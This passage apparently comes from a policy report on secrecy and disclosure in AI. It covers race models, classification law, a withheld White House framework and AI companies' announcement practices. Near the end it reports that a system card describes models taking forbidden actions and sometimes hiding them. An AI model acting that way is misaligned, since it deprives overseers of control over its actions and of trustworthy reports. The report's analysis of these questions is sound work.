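The paper's abstract states that the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. This is too simple, as the table shows and the body of the paper acknowledges. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than the alternatives, but public information is safer than private information in the first row and more dangerous in the last two.

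If teams can't see each other's capabilities, only weak teams take big risks. A weak team wins only if the other team is weak too, which quickly becomes unlikely as the maximum capability rises. If capabilities are public, two strong teams will also take big risks when they see that they are close, and close races stay fairly common.

An AI company today can't really be completely ignorant of its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought complete ignorance was close to the truth in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A company whose AI model already does most of its research has a much better idea of its capability and can't return to not knowing. The useful comparison is therefore between keeping that information private and making it public, and the result of that comparison in Armstrong and colleagues' mathematical model depends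 on the values assumed.

Adding teams makes an AI race more dangerous if capabilities are public. If capabilities are private and skill matters a lot, extra teams can make the race safer, because a weak team is less likely to beat all the others.

Several of the model's assumptions make disclosure look worse than it may be. The model has no voters, regulators or customers, so publicity can't lead anyone to demand more safety. Each team also knows exactly how much risk it is taking, which rules out the case that worried Kokotajlo and Kantrowitz, where members of a secret project believe its safety level is 0.9 when it is really 0.4. Teams choose their safety level once and can't negotiate, although Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement would need.

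The model also assumes that public information shows teams where they stand but never makes a lagging team more capable. It therefore leaves out the harm done by publishing a method, and may make disclosure look better than it is.

### What changes if luck matters

The result depends most on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In real research, a weaker team sometimes wins by luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model for a race between two states.

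They use "decisiveness" to mean how much a small advantage matters in the race. If a state's score is 0.2 higher than its rival's, their formula gives it a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 73% when it is 5, and 88% when it is 10. In the limit of infinite decisiveness, the state with the higher score always wins, and the leader's safety level is again the lead divided by the enmity.

When luck mostly determines who wins the race (low decisiveness), cutting corners helps very little, so both states are careful. Public information may increase the danger if states find out that they are close and drop their precautions, or reduce it if they find out that they are far apart and compete less. In a simulated race with an enmity of 0.9, public information was more dangerous than private information when decisiveness was above about 6, and safer below that.

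This would be very useful if anyone knew how decisive the AI race is, but Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that decisiveness is hard to measure. They expect it to be low in new fields and high near the end of a race, and they treat confidence in rapid progress as a sign that it is high. They also warn against overexcitement about language models, citing experts who thought human-level AI was decades away.

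That warning has become less convincing. By 2025, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage was predicting that computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Developers who believe such forecasts will probably behave as if the race were decisive, whether or not it is. In the model, that favours keeping capabilities private, which counts against asking companies to publish their internal test scores.

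The researchers also looked at races in which the loser's precautions matter too, since a losing team may run dangerous tests. This raised the risk whether capabilities were unknown, private or public. Each team takes less care because its own care benefits it less when the other team can also cause the disaster. This seems closer to AI than the original assumption, because a company in second place can still lose control of its model.

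The paper illustrates the model with historical cases, which I find less convincing than the algebra. One is the race to build intercontinental missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were producing missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built quickly to catch up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure of Soviet capabilities might have prevented a dangerous race. But the United States built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it knew it was ahead.

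One paper contrasts the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, with South Africa's nuclear programme. The Soviet launch in October 1957 was public, and it pushed the United States to speed up its own satellite work. South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and built five more by 1990, without setting off a race. This fits the idea that disclosure spurs rivals to race, but South Africa's neighbours may not have been able to race even if they had known.

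The atomic bomb itself is a better example of ignorance causing a race. Fear of a close German competitor drove the American project, but Germany wasn't close to building a bomb. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to take the possibility seriously, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Better information might still not have been enough, since Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

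### Closing the gap

Publishing a method can reveal a developer's lead and also shrink it. Bostrom considered the shrinking lead an important drawback of openness about science and code. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the leader.

A close race makes it hard for a developer to pause for safety work. Suppose a developer needs six more months to build and test a way of controlling its system, and can do this only after the rest of the system works. It can take that time if it has a year's lead, but if its lead is only a month, it would be giving up the race, possibly to someone less careful. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. As more developers get close to building such a system, the chance that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards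 also grows.

This fits the two-team formula. If a publication halves the lead in the example from 0.2 to 0.1, it also halves the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.2. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) also suggests that helping a laggard catch up can be dangerous. In the paper's model, if the competitors are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

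A large lead isn't always safe, though. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that an earlier paper by Stafford's group found that a larger gap meant more risk when enmity was high and less when it was low. Reasonable models of the same situation can therefore give opposite results, so treating any one of them as a forecast would be a mistake.

Other kinds of openness can make a race less dangerous. Bostrom favoured openness about a project's goals and governance, partly because competitors who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to rush or to work against it. The formula represents this as lower enmity. If the leading company convinces its rival that it will share the benefits, and enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the leader's safety level can rise from 0.4 to 0.8.

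Bostrom thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects. It gives society time to prepare and directs more safety work to where people need it, but it may also intensify the AI race. Openness also shows governments when and where to step in if they want to take over the leading project. Whether that is good or bad depends a lot on the government.

He considered a compromise in which a project publishes its science early, when the information would have spread anyway by the final stage, and stops publishing later. But openness that a company can end whenever it likes is a weak promise to share the results, so rivals would have little reason to feel less hostile.

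### Showing a capability on purpose

Rivals can learn about a capability as a side effect of public disclosure, but sometimes a state wants them to know, for example to deter them from attacking. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) studied military capabilities that work well only while they are secret. They found that a state is more likely to reveal such a capability if it might be able to duplicate the capability, and if it doubts that the adversary can respond with countermeasures.

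*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes how the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s and kept this secret because the Soviets could respond by making their submarines quieter. After a spy ring told the Soviets, the Americans took years to recover some of the capability. The paper also describes how the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic in 1983 to prove that the Soviets were lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. This was less risky because the Americans had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

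Disclosure doesn't destroy the value of most AI capabilities the way it destroyed the value of the submarine tracking. A model that writes good code will write equally good code after a rival hears about it. A previously unknown flaw in someone's software is much closer to Green and Long's cases, because it can't be exploited once the owner fixes it. A spy agency would see that fix as a loss, while a company that wants to protect the public would disclose the flaw to get it fixed.

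Governments and companies can also show what a technology can do while hiding how it works. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, criticises the idea that a state must choose between concealing and revealing. A state could, for instance, show that it can hit ships from a certain distance but keep the missile's technical details secret. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar in December 2026, when they announced that their models had found weaknesses in encryption but named no algorithms.

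People may not believe a government that discloses a capability, because governments can make dramatic claims about capabilities they don't have, as Khrushchev did. Green and Long report that in the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked, while feeding them false information about how. This would be a bad solution for an AI company, because false details planted to mislead competitors would mislead legislators too.

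Military strategists also see disclosure as a way to make a rival waste money. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, discusses revealing part of a capability so that competitors spend resources defending against something they don't fully understand. This idea is dangerous to apply to AI because a competitor that overestimates a company's lead may spend the money on catching up and drop its own precautions, as the United States did during the missile race. The competitor might even attack. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argued that leaders may strike first because they believe a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, even if they are wrong.

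Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, drew the opposite lesson from the danger of false beliefs. AI has no equivalent of missiles that a satellite can count, so governments can easily imagine the worst about each other. She wanted governments and competing companies to be able to follow test results and the scale of training without seeing a model's full design or data. She conceded that transparency might put a state at a disadvantage if its rival stayed secretive. Her proposal is plausible if the main danger is overestimating a distant rival. If two rivals are close, the race models suggest that accurate information could make things worse.

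### When publication helps defenders

Besides competitors who want to build the technology, there are people who want to use it to do harm. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a way to judge whether a publication helps these attackers more than it helps defenders.

A publication helps attackers only if they can use the information and wouldn't have got it anyway. The people who gain most are therefore those of middling ability, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Suppose a company publishes its method for letting a model do research for a week without supervision. A leading laboratory might have found the method on its own within months, and a lone criminal may not have the computing power to use it. A well-funded group with competent but unoriginal engineers would gain a lot.

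Different parts of the same publication help different people. The main scientific idea is most useful to experts who were already close to it. The code helps people who couldn't have written it from the paper, and the weights help people who can't afford to train the model. Better AI probably widens the range of people a publication helps, since a model can explain a technical paper to an attacker and write the missing code.

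Publication helps defenders if it tells them something new that they can act on. The case for openness is strongest for software flaws. A company can often fix a flaw within weeks, automatic updates can deliver the fix to millions of computers, and the fix usually removes the problem completely. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves. It therefore often makes sense to publish a flaw after giving the company time to fix it.

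Locks are a worse case. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. There was no simple fix, because people would have had to replace locks all over the world by hand. Nuclear technology is worse still. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a blueprint for a uranium-enrichment centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

They thought that misuse of AI research was often harder to defend against than software flaws, because many misuses exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that. A program that detects artificial voices would help, but someone would have to run it on private calls and deal with its false alarms, and attackers could train their systems to evade it.

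They tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They based this on general reasoning and a few examples, not on a count of actual attacks. Whether disclosure helps or harms security also varies within AI. When a model such as Mythos Preview finds flaws in software, defenders can fix them once they know about them. Disclosing the method for finding flaws is riskier, because attackers could use it to find new ones faster than defenders can fix the old ones.

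Even if publishing research would clearly do more to help misuse than to prevent it, other benefits could still justify publishing it. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left out benefits such as scientific progress and civilian control of research. Their argument also applies much less to policy information, such as who can switch off a model.

### Do rivals already know?

A common reply is that disclosure makes no difference to serious rivals, because they have spies or are already racing as hard as they can. In the race model, perfect spying has the same effect as public information. If every competitor already knows that the company's model does most of its research, announcing this doesn't make the race more dangerous, and the public learns something important.

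But spying doesn't always work. The Soviets apparently didn't know how well the Americans could track their submarines until the spy ring told them. Even good spies need time, and their governments may not believe them. A public announcement from a company is easier to believe than a rumour from one employee, and it reaches competitors who have no spies.

The reply is even weaker for technical methods. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. That would be a very long time in AI, where a leading company may be only months ahead. If several companies have already found the same method, keeping it secret is much less useful.

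There is also some evidence that AI companies are not yet racing as hard as they can. Brundage noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said in published policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. He added that outside testing before a release typically lasted days or weeks, while two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He thought the change came partly from better safety procedures and partly from competition. If companies still adjust their precautions in response to each other, news about a competitor can make them less careful.

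For misuse, the reply covers only the most capable attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that a state may be able to reproduce a published result without help, but many other attackers have less talent and computing power. An attacker who can copy a result from a paper also may not be able to come up with the idea independently.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the related argument that someone else will soon publish the same work. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make, since otherwise everyone can use everyone else as an excuse. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of its largest GPT-2 model, which could write convincing text, because it feared misuse. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version, partly to show that the delay was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe's principle is a good one for a profession setting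 its rules, but it is less helpful to a single company that has good reason to expect a competitor to publish next month. Keeping quiet would gain that company only a month, though the delay may still be worthwhile if defenders can use it to protect themselves.

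## How governments decide what stays secret

An American official who wants to classify information has to meet several conditions and set a date when the secrecy ends, whereas a company can keep quiet about its model for any reason. The official's rules come from an executive order that the Obama administration issued in 2009. That order was still the source of the current rules in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system.

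### The American procedure

Suppose an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and gathers electronic intelligence, tests a new AI model and finds that it can break into the control systems of power stations. The analyst would need an official with classification authority to declare the result secret. The president, vice-president and heads of certain agencies have this authority and can delegate it in writing.

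The information must also belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control. It must concern a subject on a list that includes cryptology, weaknesses in important systems, and "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". Finally, the official must reasonably expect that a leak would damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage. The information is Confidential if the official expects "damage", Secret if they expect "serious damage", and Top Secret if they expect "exceptionally grave damage".

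The test result easily meets all these conditions. In harder cases, the order bars officials from classifying information if they have significant doubt about the need to, but under its terms nobody can enforce this rule in court. Like Reagan's 1982 order, it forbids officials to use secrecy to hide wrongdoing, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

The official should choose the earliest suitable end date. If none is obvious, the default is ten years, which the official can extend to 25. Historically valuable records normally become public automatically after 25 years, though agencies can exempt some, such as those that would weaken American codes. These periods make sense for a warplane that stays in service for decades, but they are very long for AI, since the GPT-2 model that OpenAI held back in 2019 is already obsolete.

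Officials make few of these decisions. Most classified documents are classified because someone has copied or summarised information that was already secret, which is known as derivative classification. In the 2016 fiscal year, agencies reported 39,240 original decisions and 55,206,368 derivative ones, or about 1,400 derivative decisions for every original one (Price, 2017, *Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President*). The figures are old, but classification under the order still works this way. If an official decides that all results from a certain AI test are Secret, hundreds of people may apply that decision to emails and slides without considering what damage a leak would do.

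People with access to classified information can challenge its classification, and members of the public can ask an agency to review a particular document. Both can appeal to a panel of senior officials, and only the president can overturn the panel's decisions. The panel is slow. ISOO reported that more than 1,200 appeals were waiting, over half of them because agencies had missed their deadlines.

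The Public Interest Declassification Board, an official advisory body, also presses for more openness, but it can only make recommendations. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the board asked for the release of 17 interview transcripts from the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001. The transcripts were still classified more than two decades later, against the commission's wishes.

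A president can ignore much of this caution and allow records to be released. In July 2026 Trump said that the acting intelligence director, Bill Pulte, could declassify "whatever" records he wanted, according to Defense One's *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* (2026). A former official worried that this could expose methods of breaking into computers. Under the 2009 order, the director is expected to first consult the agency that produced the intelligence, but a president issued that order and another president can change it.

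### Information that is secret from the start

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 replacement, information about the design of nuclear weapons or the production of their explosive material is "restricted data" unless the government has declassified it. No official has to decide that it is secret or describe the damage its release could cause. The law also makes no exception for people who work it out themselves, which is why such information is often called "born secret".

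Secrecy about the hydrogen bomb had limited what the public could learn even before the best-known test of this idea. In 1950 *Scientific American* burned 3,000 copies of an issue after the Atomic Energy Commission objected to an article by the physicist Hans Bethe. Three years later, newspapers reported that the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb. American scientists who knew the device was actually a more powerful kind of atomic bomb couldn't say so.

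In 1978 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, commissioned the journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland used public sources to piece together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. When a congressman sent the Department of Energy questions on Morland's behalf, the department classified the request.

The government sued in March 1979 to stop publication of Morland's account, arguing that it was restricted data even though he had built it from public material. American courts very rarely stop a publication in advance, and the Supreme Court had refused to do so in 1971, when newspapers obtained a secret history of the Vietnam War. But Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary ban because he thought the possible harm from spreading hydrogen bombs was too great to risk a mistake.

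The hearings show how awkward it is to argue about a secret. Morland and his editors refused security clearances because they would have had to sign agreements limiting what they could write, so they couldn't attend the closed hearings about their own article. Their lawyers got clearances but weren't allowed to tell their clients what they heard.

While the case continued, a researcher found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where the government had put it by mistake. In September a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No higher court decided whether the government can keep a citizen's own deductions secret.

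The government's argument had some merit, because putting scattered facts together takes skill, and the result can help someone who couldn't have done it. The ordinary classification order follows the same reasoning and lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new. But by suing, the government also revealed that Morland had got something right. This created a much larger attention hazard than a magazine with about 40,000 readers could have created by itself.

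The problem is harder now that an AI model can piece the information together. Morland took months to write one article, but a model could give a similar answer to anyone who asked. A court ban on the article would have stopped one publication. To get the same effect today, the government would have to control what a model can work out.

### Private inventions and academic research

The government can also use patent secrecy orders to stop private inventors from disclosing their inventions. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies, and must issue an order if one of them concludes that publication would harm national security. An order lasts for a year, but the agency can renew it repeatedly. The inventor can claim compensation for the order, but can go to prison for disobeying it. The earlier evidence on these orders suggests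 they also slow down other inventors.

In the late 1970s, the NSA's dispute with academic cryptographers tested this law and the rules on arms exports. Governments had dominated cryptography until university researchers began publishing powerful new methods. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned a professional society for engineers that discussing this research at international meetings could break export law. The agency said Meyer had acted on his own. Martin Hellman of Stanford University still spoke at a conference that autumn, but he presented two of his students' papers himself because the university's lawyer thought a professor would be easier to defend than a student.

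The following year, the patent office imposed secrecy orders on a cipher device invented by the Wisconsin computer scientist George Davida and on a voice scrambler designed by private inventors in Seattle. The inventors complained publicly, and the government withdrew both orders within months.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then argued the agency's case in public, which was unusual. He worried that open research would help foreign governments protect their messages, and raised the possibility of new legal controls. A study group convened by the American Council on Education, which represents universities, instead recommended voluntary review in 1981. Researchers could send papers to the NSA before publication and could refuse any changes the agency asked for. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he didn't think the NSA had shown that any restraint was necessary.

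Voluntary review was much better for researchers than a ban, but it did little to keep a field secret once many people worked in it. In 1989, after the NSA objected, Xerox agreed not to publish a paper on fast encryption by its researcher Ralph Merkle, but the programmer John Gilmore got a copy and posted it online. Cryptography from this period later protected internet shopping and banking. Outsiders can't properly weigh that benefit against the harm to intelligence work, because the NSA has kept most evidence of the harm secret.

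The Reagan administration's 1985 directive NSDD-189 made it national policy to keep the results of fundamental scientific research unrestricted as far as possible. If federally funded fundamental research needs controls for national security, the government should classify it. Otherwise, officials shouldn't restrict it unless a law requires them to. This rules out a vague middle category of unclassified research that officials would rather keep unpublished.

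The directive defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and explicitly contrasts it with proprietary research. A federally funded university study of how models deceive their testers fits this definition well, but a company's unpublished training method does not.

### Keeping or reporting software flaws

When an intelligence agency discovers a flaw in widely used software, it has to choose between getting the flaw fixed and using it to spy on people, knowing that a criminal or a foreign government may find it too. The United States makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The first Trump administration published the charter for this process in November 2017.

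An agency that finds a new software flaw reports it to a secretariat and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. The other agencies normally have five working days to agree or object. If they can't settle a disagreement, a review board votes, and an agency that loses can appeal to the White House. The board considers how many people use the software, how badly an attacker could hurt them, and whether others are likely to find the flaw. It weighs this against the flaw's value for intelligence and police work, and considers the effects on companies and allies. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it should reconsider the decision within a year.

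Critics think this review process favours secrecy. The NSA runs the secretariat and is also one of the agencies that most want to use the flaws. The board includes departments concerned with defence and commerce, but no one who represents the people the flaws put at risk. The charter also lets agencies exclude from review some flaws covered by agreements with foreign partners or private sellers. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside group to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, then said it couldn't submit the flaw for review because it hadn't bought the technical details.

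The worst known case is EternalBlue, an NSA tool for breaking into Windows computers. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years before warning Microsoft, which issued a fix in March 2017. Hackers published the stolen tool in April, and in May criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals that hadn't installed the fix.

The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. That figure doesn't show how serious the other 9% were, or how long the agency had used the 91% before disclosing them. According to a short official report, the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten that it had kept secret in earlier years. The report didn't include the number still secret, so readers couldn't work out what share of flaws had been disclosed.

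### Which powers reach an AI company?

In the earlier example, a company's model took over most of its research in May. If the company paid for the work itself, the government can't classify its training method under the 2009 order, however dangerous the method might be, because the government doesn't own or control the method and the company didn't produce it for the government.

This changes if the company does classified work under a government contract or, less obviously, if the NSA tests the model. The government can classify its own test results and share them with the company on condition that it keeps them secret. The company might then know something important about its own model that it can't tell its customers. It could still publish the same finding if its staff had made it independently, but it would have to be careful to show that they had.

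A patent secrecy order could cover the training method only if the company applied for a patent. Companies that want to keep a method secret from competitors have a good reason not to apply, because patents are normally published. Secrecy orders therefore apply only to inventors who were planning to disclose something.

The Atomic Energy Act could apply directly to an AI company. If the company's model produced a new nuclear weapon design, that design could immediately be restricted data, even if nobody at the company had a clearance. The *Progressive* case left it unclear how far the government could enforce this. Congress would have to pass a new law to give dangerous AI research the same status. Such a law would be hard to write, because the techniques that make a model better at designing weapons may also make it better at helping students with chemistry.

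The Vulnerabilities Equities Process covers flaws the government knows about. It doesn't require a company to report software flaws its AI model finds, or stop the company from warning the software's maker. Export rules can limit what a company sends abroad, but they usually don't apply to published research.

An American AI company can mostly decide for itself what to say about its own research. Officials may still be able to influence that decision, because a company that wants government contracts or early warning of new rules may agree to things the law doesn't require.

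### The unpublished White House framework

The Trump administration has built its oversight of frontier models on this kind of agreement. The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed on 2 June, told officials to create a classified process for testing how well models can attack computers. The director of the NSA decides which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government 30 days of access to these models before other "trusted partners" get them. The order says it doesn't authorise compulsory licences.

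It also told officials to write a voluntary framework explaining how this would work, but didn't require them to classify or publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was complete but wouldn't disclose its contents. The official said, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them".

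Outsiders know about the framework's contents mostly from unnamed people. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it leaves out open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. During the government's review, a company would have to limit its own employees' access to the model and keep detailed records of who used it.

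Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that companies invited to a meeting could read the final document but couldn't scan or photograph it. It also found that the framework had no process for telling the public about harm caused by a model before its release. Many other companies didn't know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

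The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, the main American law on access to government records, and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), it argued that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress or the public. "Choosing" may be too strong a word because the system is voluntary, though a company might reasonably worry about refusing. Semafor reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and right also asked for the framework to be published. It was still secret in October, when Democrats were pressing for answers, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

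On 30 October the US government refused to release any of the 30 records, totalling 60 pages, that it had found on its framework for reviewing AI models before release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarised the government's list of the records. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but its account is detailed and fits the other reporting. One record was the framework itself, which was seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 were messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners for a model. The last was a draft executive order, which the government offered as the record of its legal authority.

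The government withheld the framework partly on national security grounds, which normally means that it is classified. This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified it later. The 2009 order allows them to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only if a senior official is personally involved or directs it. Bot Mutiny's account doesn't give a date, but it quotes the government as expecting "grave damage" from disclosure, which falls between the order's definitions of Secret and Top Secret.

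Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. If the NSA published its tests, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. Spies could use the list of trusted partners to choose whose computers to attack. But it is much harder to see how a foreign government could use an explanation of the framework's legal basis, or of what a company agrees to when it joins. When classified details make up a small part of a document, the 2009 order directs officials to put them in a separate annex whenever practicable. The government says none of the seven pages can be released, even in part. A judge can test that claim by reading the pages, which the public can't do, but Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on it.

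### How Britain does it

Britain relies more on informal understandings with the press. A committee of officials and journalists issues standing advice, known as DSMA notices, on subjects such as nuclear weapons and intelligence operations. An editor with a story like Morland's could ask the committee's secretary which details would be dangerous, then publish the rest. Editors can ignore the advice, but the government can still go to court, and it can use the Official Secrets Act to prosecute officials who leak.

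GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, also has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws. According to an outline it published in 2018, the default is to disclose, and the head of its cyber defence arm chairs the senior committee. This gives defenders a stronger position than in the American process, though the cyber defence arm is still part of an intelligence agency.

For a document like the White House framework, the biggest difference between the US and Britain is in the law on public access. American judges consider whether the government classified a document properly, and they usually defer heavily to officials. In Britain, a department that cites national security must normally also show that the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. An independent Information Commissioner can disagree and order publication, subject to appeals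 and a rarely used ministerial veto.

That might get a British requester the rules for companies, with the test threshold removed. But British law has no such balancing test for information that comes from or relates to GCHQ. If GCHQ chose which models to cover, as the NSA does in the United States, much of a British framework could stay secret too.

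## How AI companies decide what to announce

AI companies mostly write their own rules about what to announce and publish few of them, whereas officials who classify information have published rules to follow. Outsiders have to infer the unpublished rules from the documents that accompany new models, news reports based on unnamed staff, and companies' explanations after something goes wrong.

### From a finding to an announcement

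Researchers who invented a method that let their company's model do research for a week without supervision would probably want to publish it, because papers build their reputations. Practice varies between companies, but the researchers would normally send a draft to their managers, and safety staff would consider how someone could misuse the method. Lawyers would look for patentable ideas, personal data and sentences that could hurt the company in court. Product staff would ask how long the company would keep its lead over competitors after publishing.

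The company could then approve the paper, cut the most useful parts, or refuse to publish it. It could also impose a competitive embargo, holding the paper until competitors were likely to have caught up. A refusal leaves no public trace, so outsiders can't count the papers a company has blocked.

Findings about a new model usually end up in its system card. Anthropic describes part of the process in the card for Mythos Preview. Specialists write up their results, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how the model changes the company's assessment of catastrophic risk. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report, a policy that it wrote and can change requires it to publish a discussion of the difference. The risk reports also cover internal models that the company judges to add significant risk.

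Anthropic has a more definite timetable for disclosing software flaws. When Claude Mythos Preview finds a serious flaw, hired experts check it before Anthropic tells the software's maintainers. Anthropic then publishes the details within 135 days, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

### GPT-2, GPT-4 and Google DeepMind

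OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 was an early public test of how to withhold an AI model. In February the company published a paper describing the model's design and size, but released only a version less than a tenth as large. It released larger versions over the next nine months, ending with the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. Two Brown students also showed that, despite the delay, capable people could build a copy from the paper's description.

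OpenAI published how GPT-2 worked before it let people use the model. When it announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave paying customers access the same day but left the model's size, design, hardware, computing power, data and training method out of the technical report. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition.

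Google DeepMind was known for publishing its research. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former researchers, that the company had made publishing much harder. It placed a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said they couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer today. Google researchers published that design in 2017, and nearly all language models now use it.

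Some of the newspaper's sources also said that DeepMind had blocked a paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT and research that made its own Gemini models look worse than competitors' models. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security weaknesses. These accounts are hard to check because they come from unnamed people describing internal arguments. If the newspaper's sources are right, DeepMind used its review partly to avoid embarrassment.

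AI companies have continued to disclose less technical detail about their models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, or weights. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) found that documentation of later models was scattered across system cards, product pages and release notes, and that OpenAI shared less technical detail as more people used its models. A major release in 2026 usually comes with test scores and a system card. Readers can learn a lot about what the model does and how the company tested it, but little about how it was built.

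### The announcement of Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided to announce Mythos Preview without making it generally available, which reminded many people of GPT-2. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI had a vague worry about what a new text generator might do, while Anthropic had a model that could already find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

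Anthropic published detailed evidence of Mythos Preview's ability to attack software. In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues gave models a set of flaws in the Firefox browser and asked for working attacks. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when they repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program overnight, and it had finished an attack by morning.

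The system card included some unflattering information. Anthropic reported that its models had in rare cases taken actions they clearly weren't allowed to take, and in even rarer cases seemed to hide them. Late in testing, it had discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate what its models could do. It had also been worried enough about Mythos Preview to run a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use it widely, a step it had never taken before. The public learned about that review six weeks after internal use began.

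Anthropic gave only its partners access to the model and withheld the details of nearly all the flaws. Maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws by April, so a full list would have helped attackers. For some of the secret flaws, Anthropic published a hash, which is a short code computed from a document. The hash doesn't reveal the document, but even a small change to the document produces a different hash. When Anthropic publishes the document later, readers can check that the company already had it in April. Until then, they have to trust the company about how serious these flaws are.

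The company also disclosed little about how it made the model. The system card describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, other datasets and text generated by models, a description from which a competitor would learn almost nothing.

Carlini and colleagues said they limited the release to give defenders a head start. They expect AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers, as older programs that search for flaws automatically did, but think attackers could benefit more at first. In a later post, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) said they were most worried that the model could combine several flaws into a complete attack.

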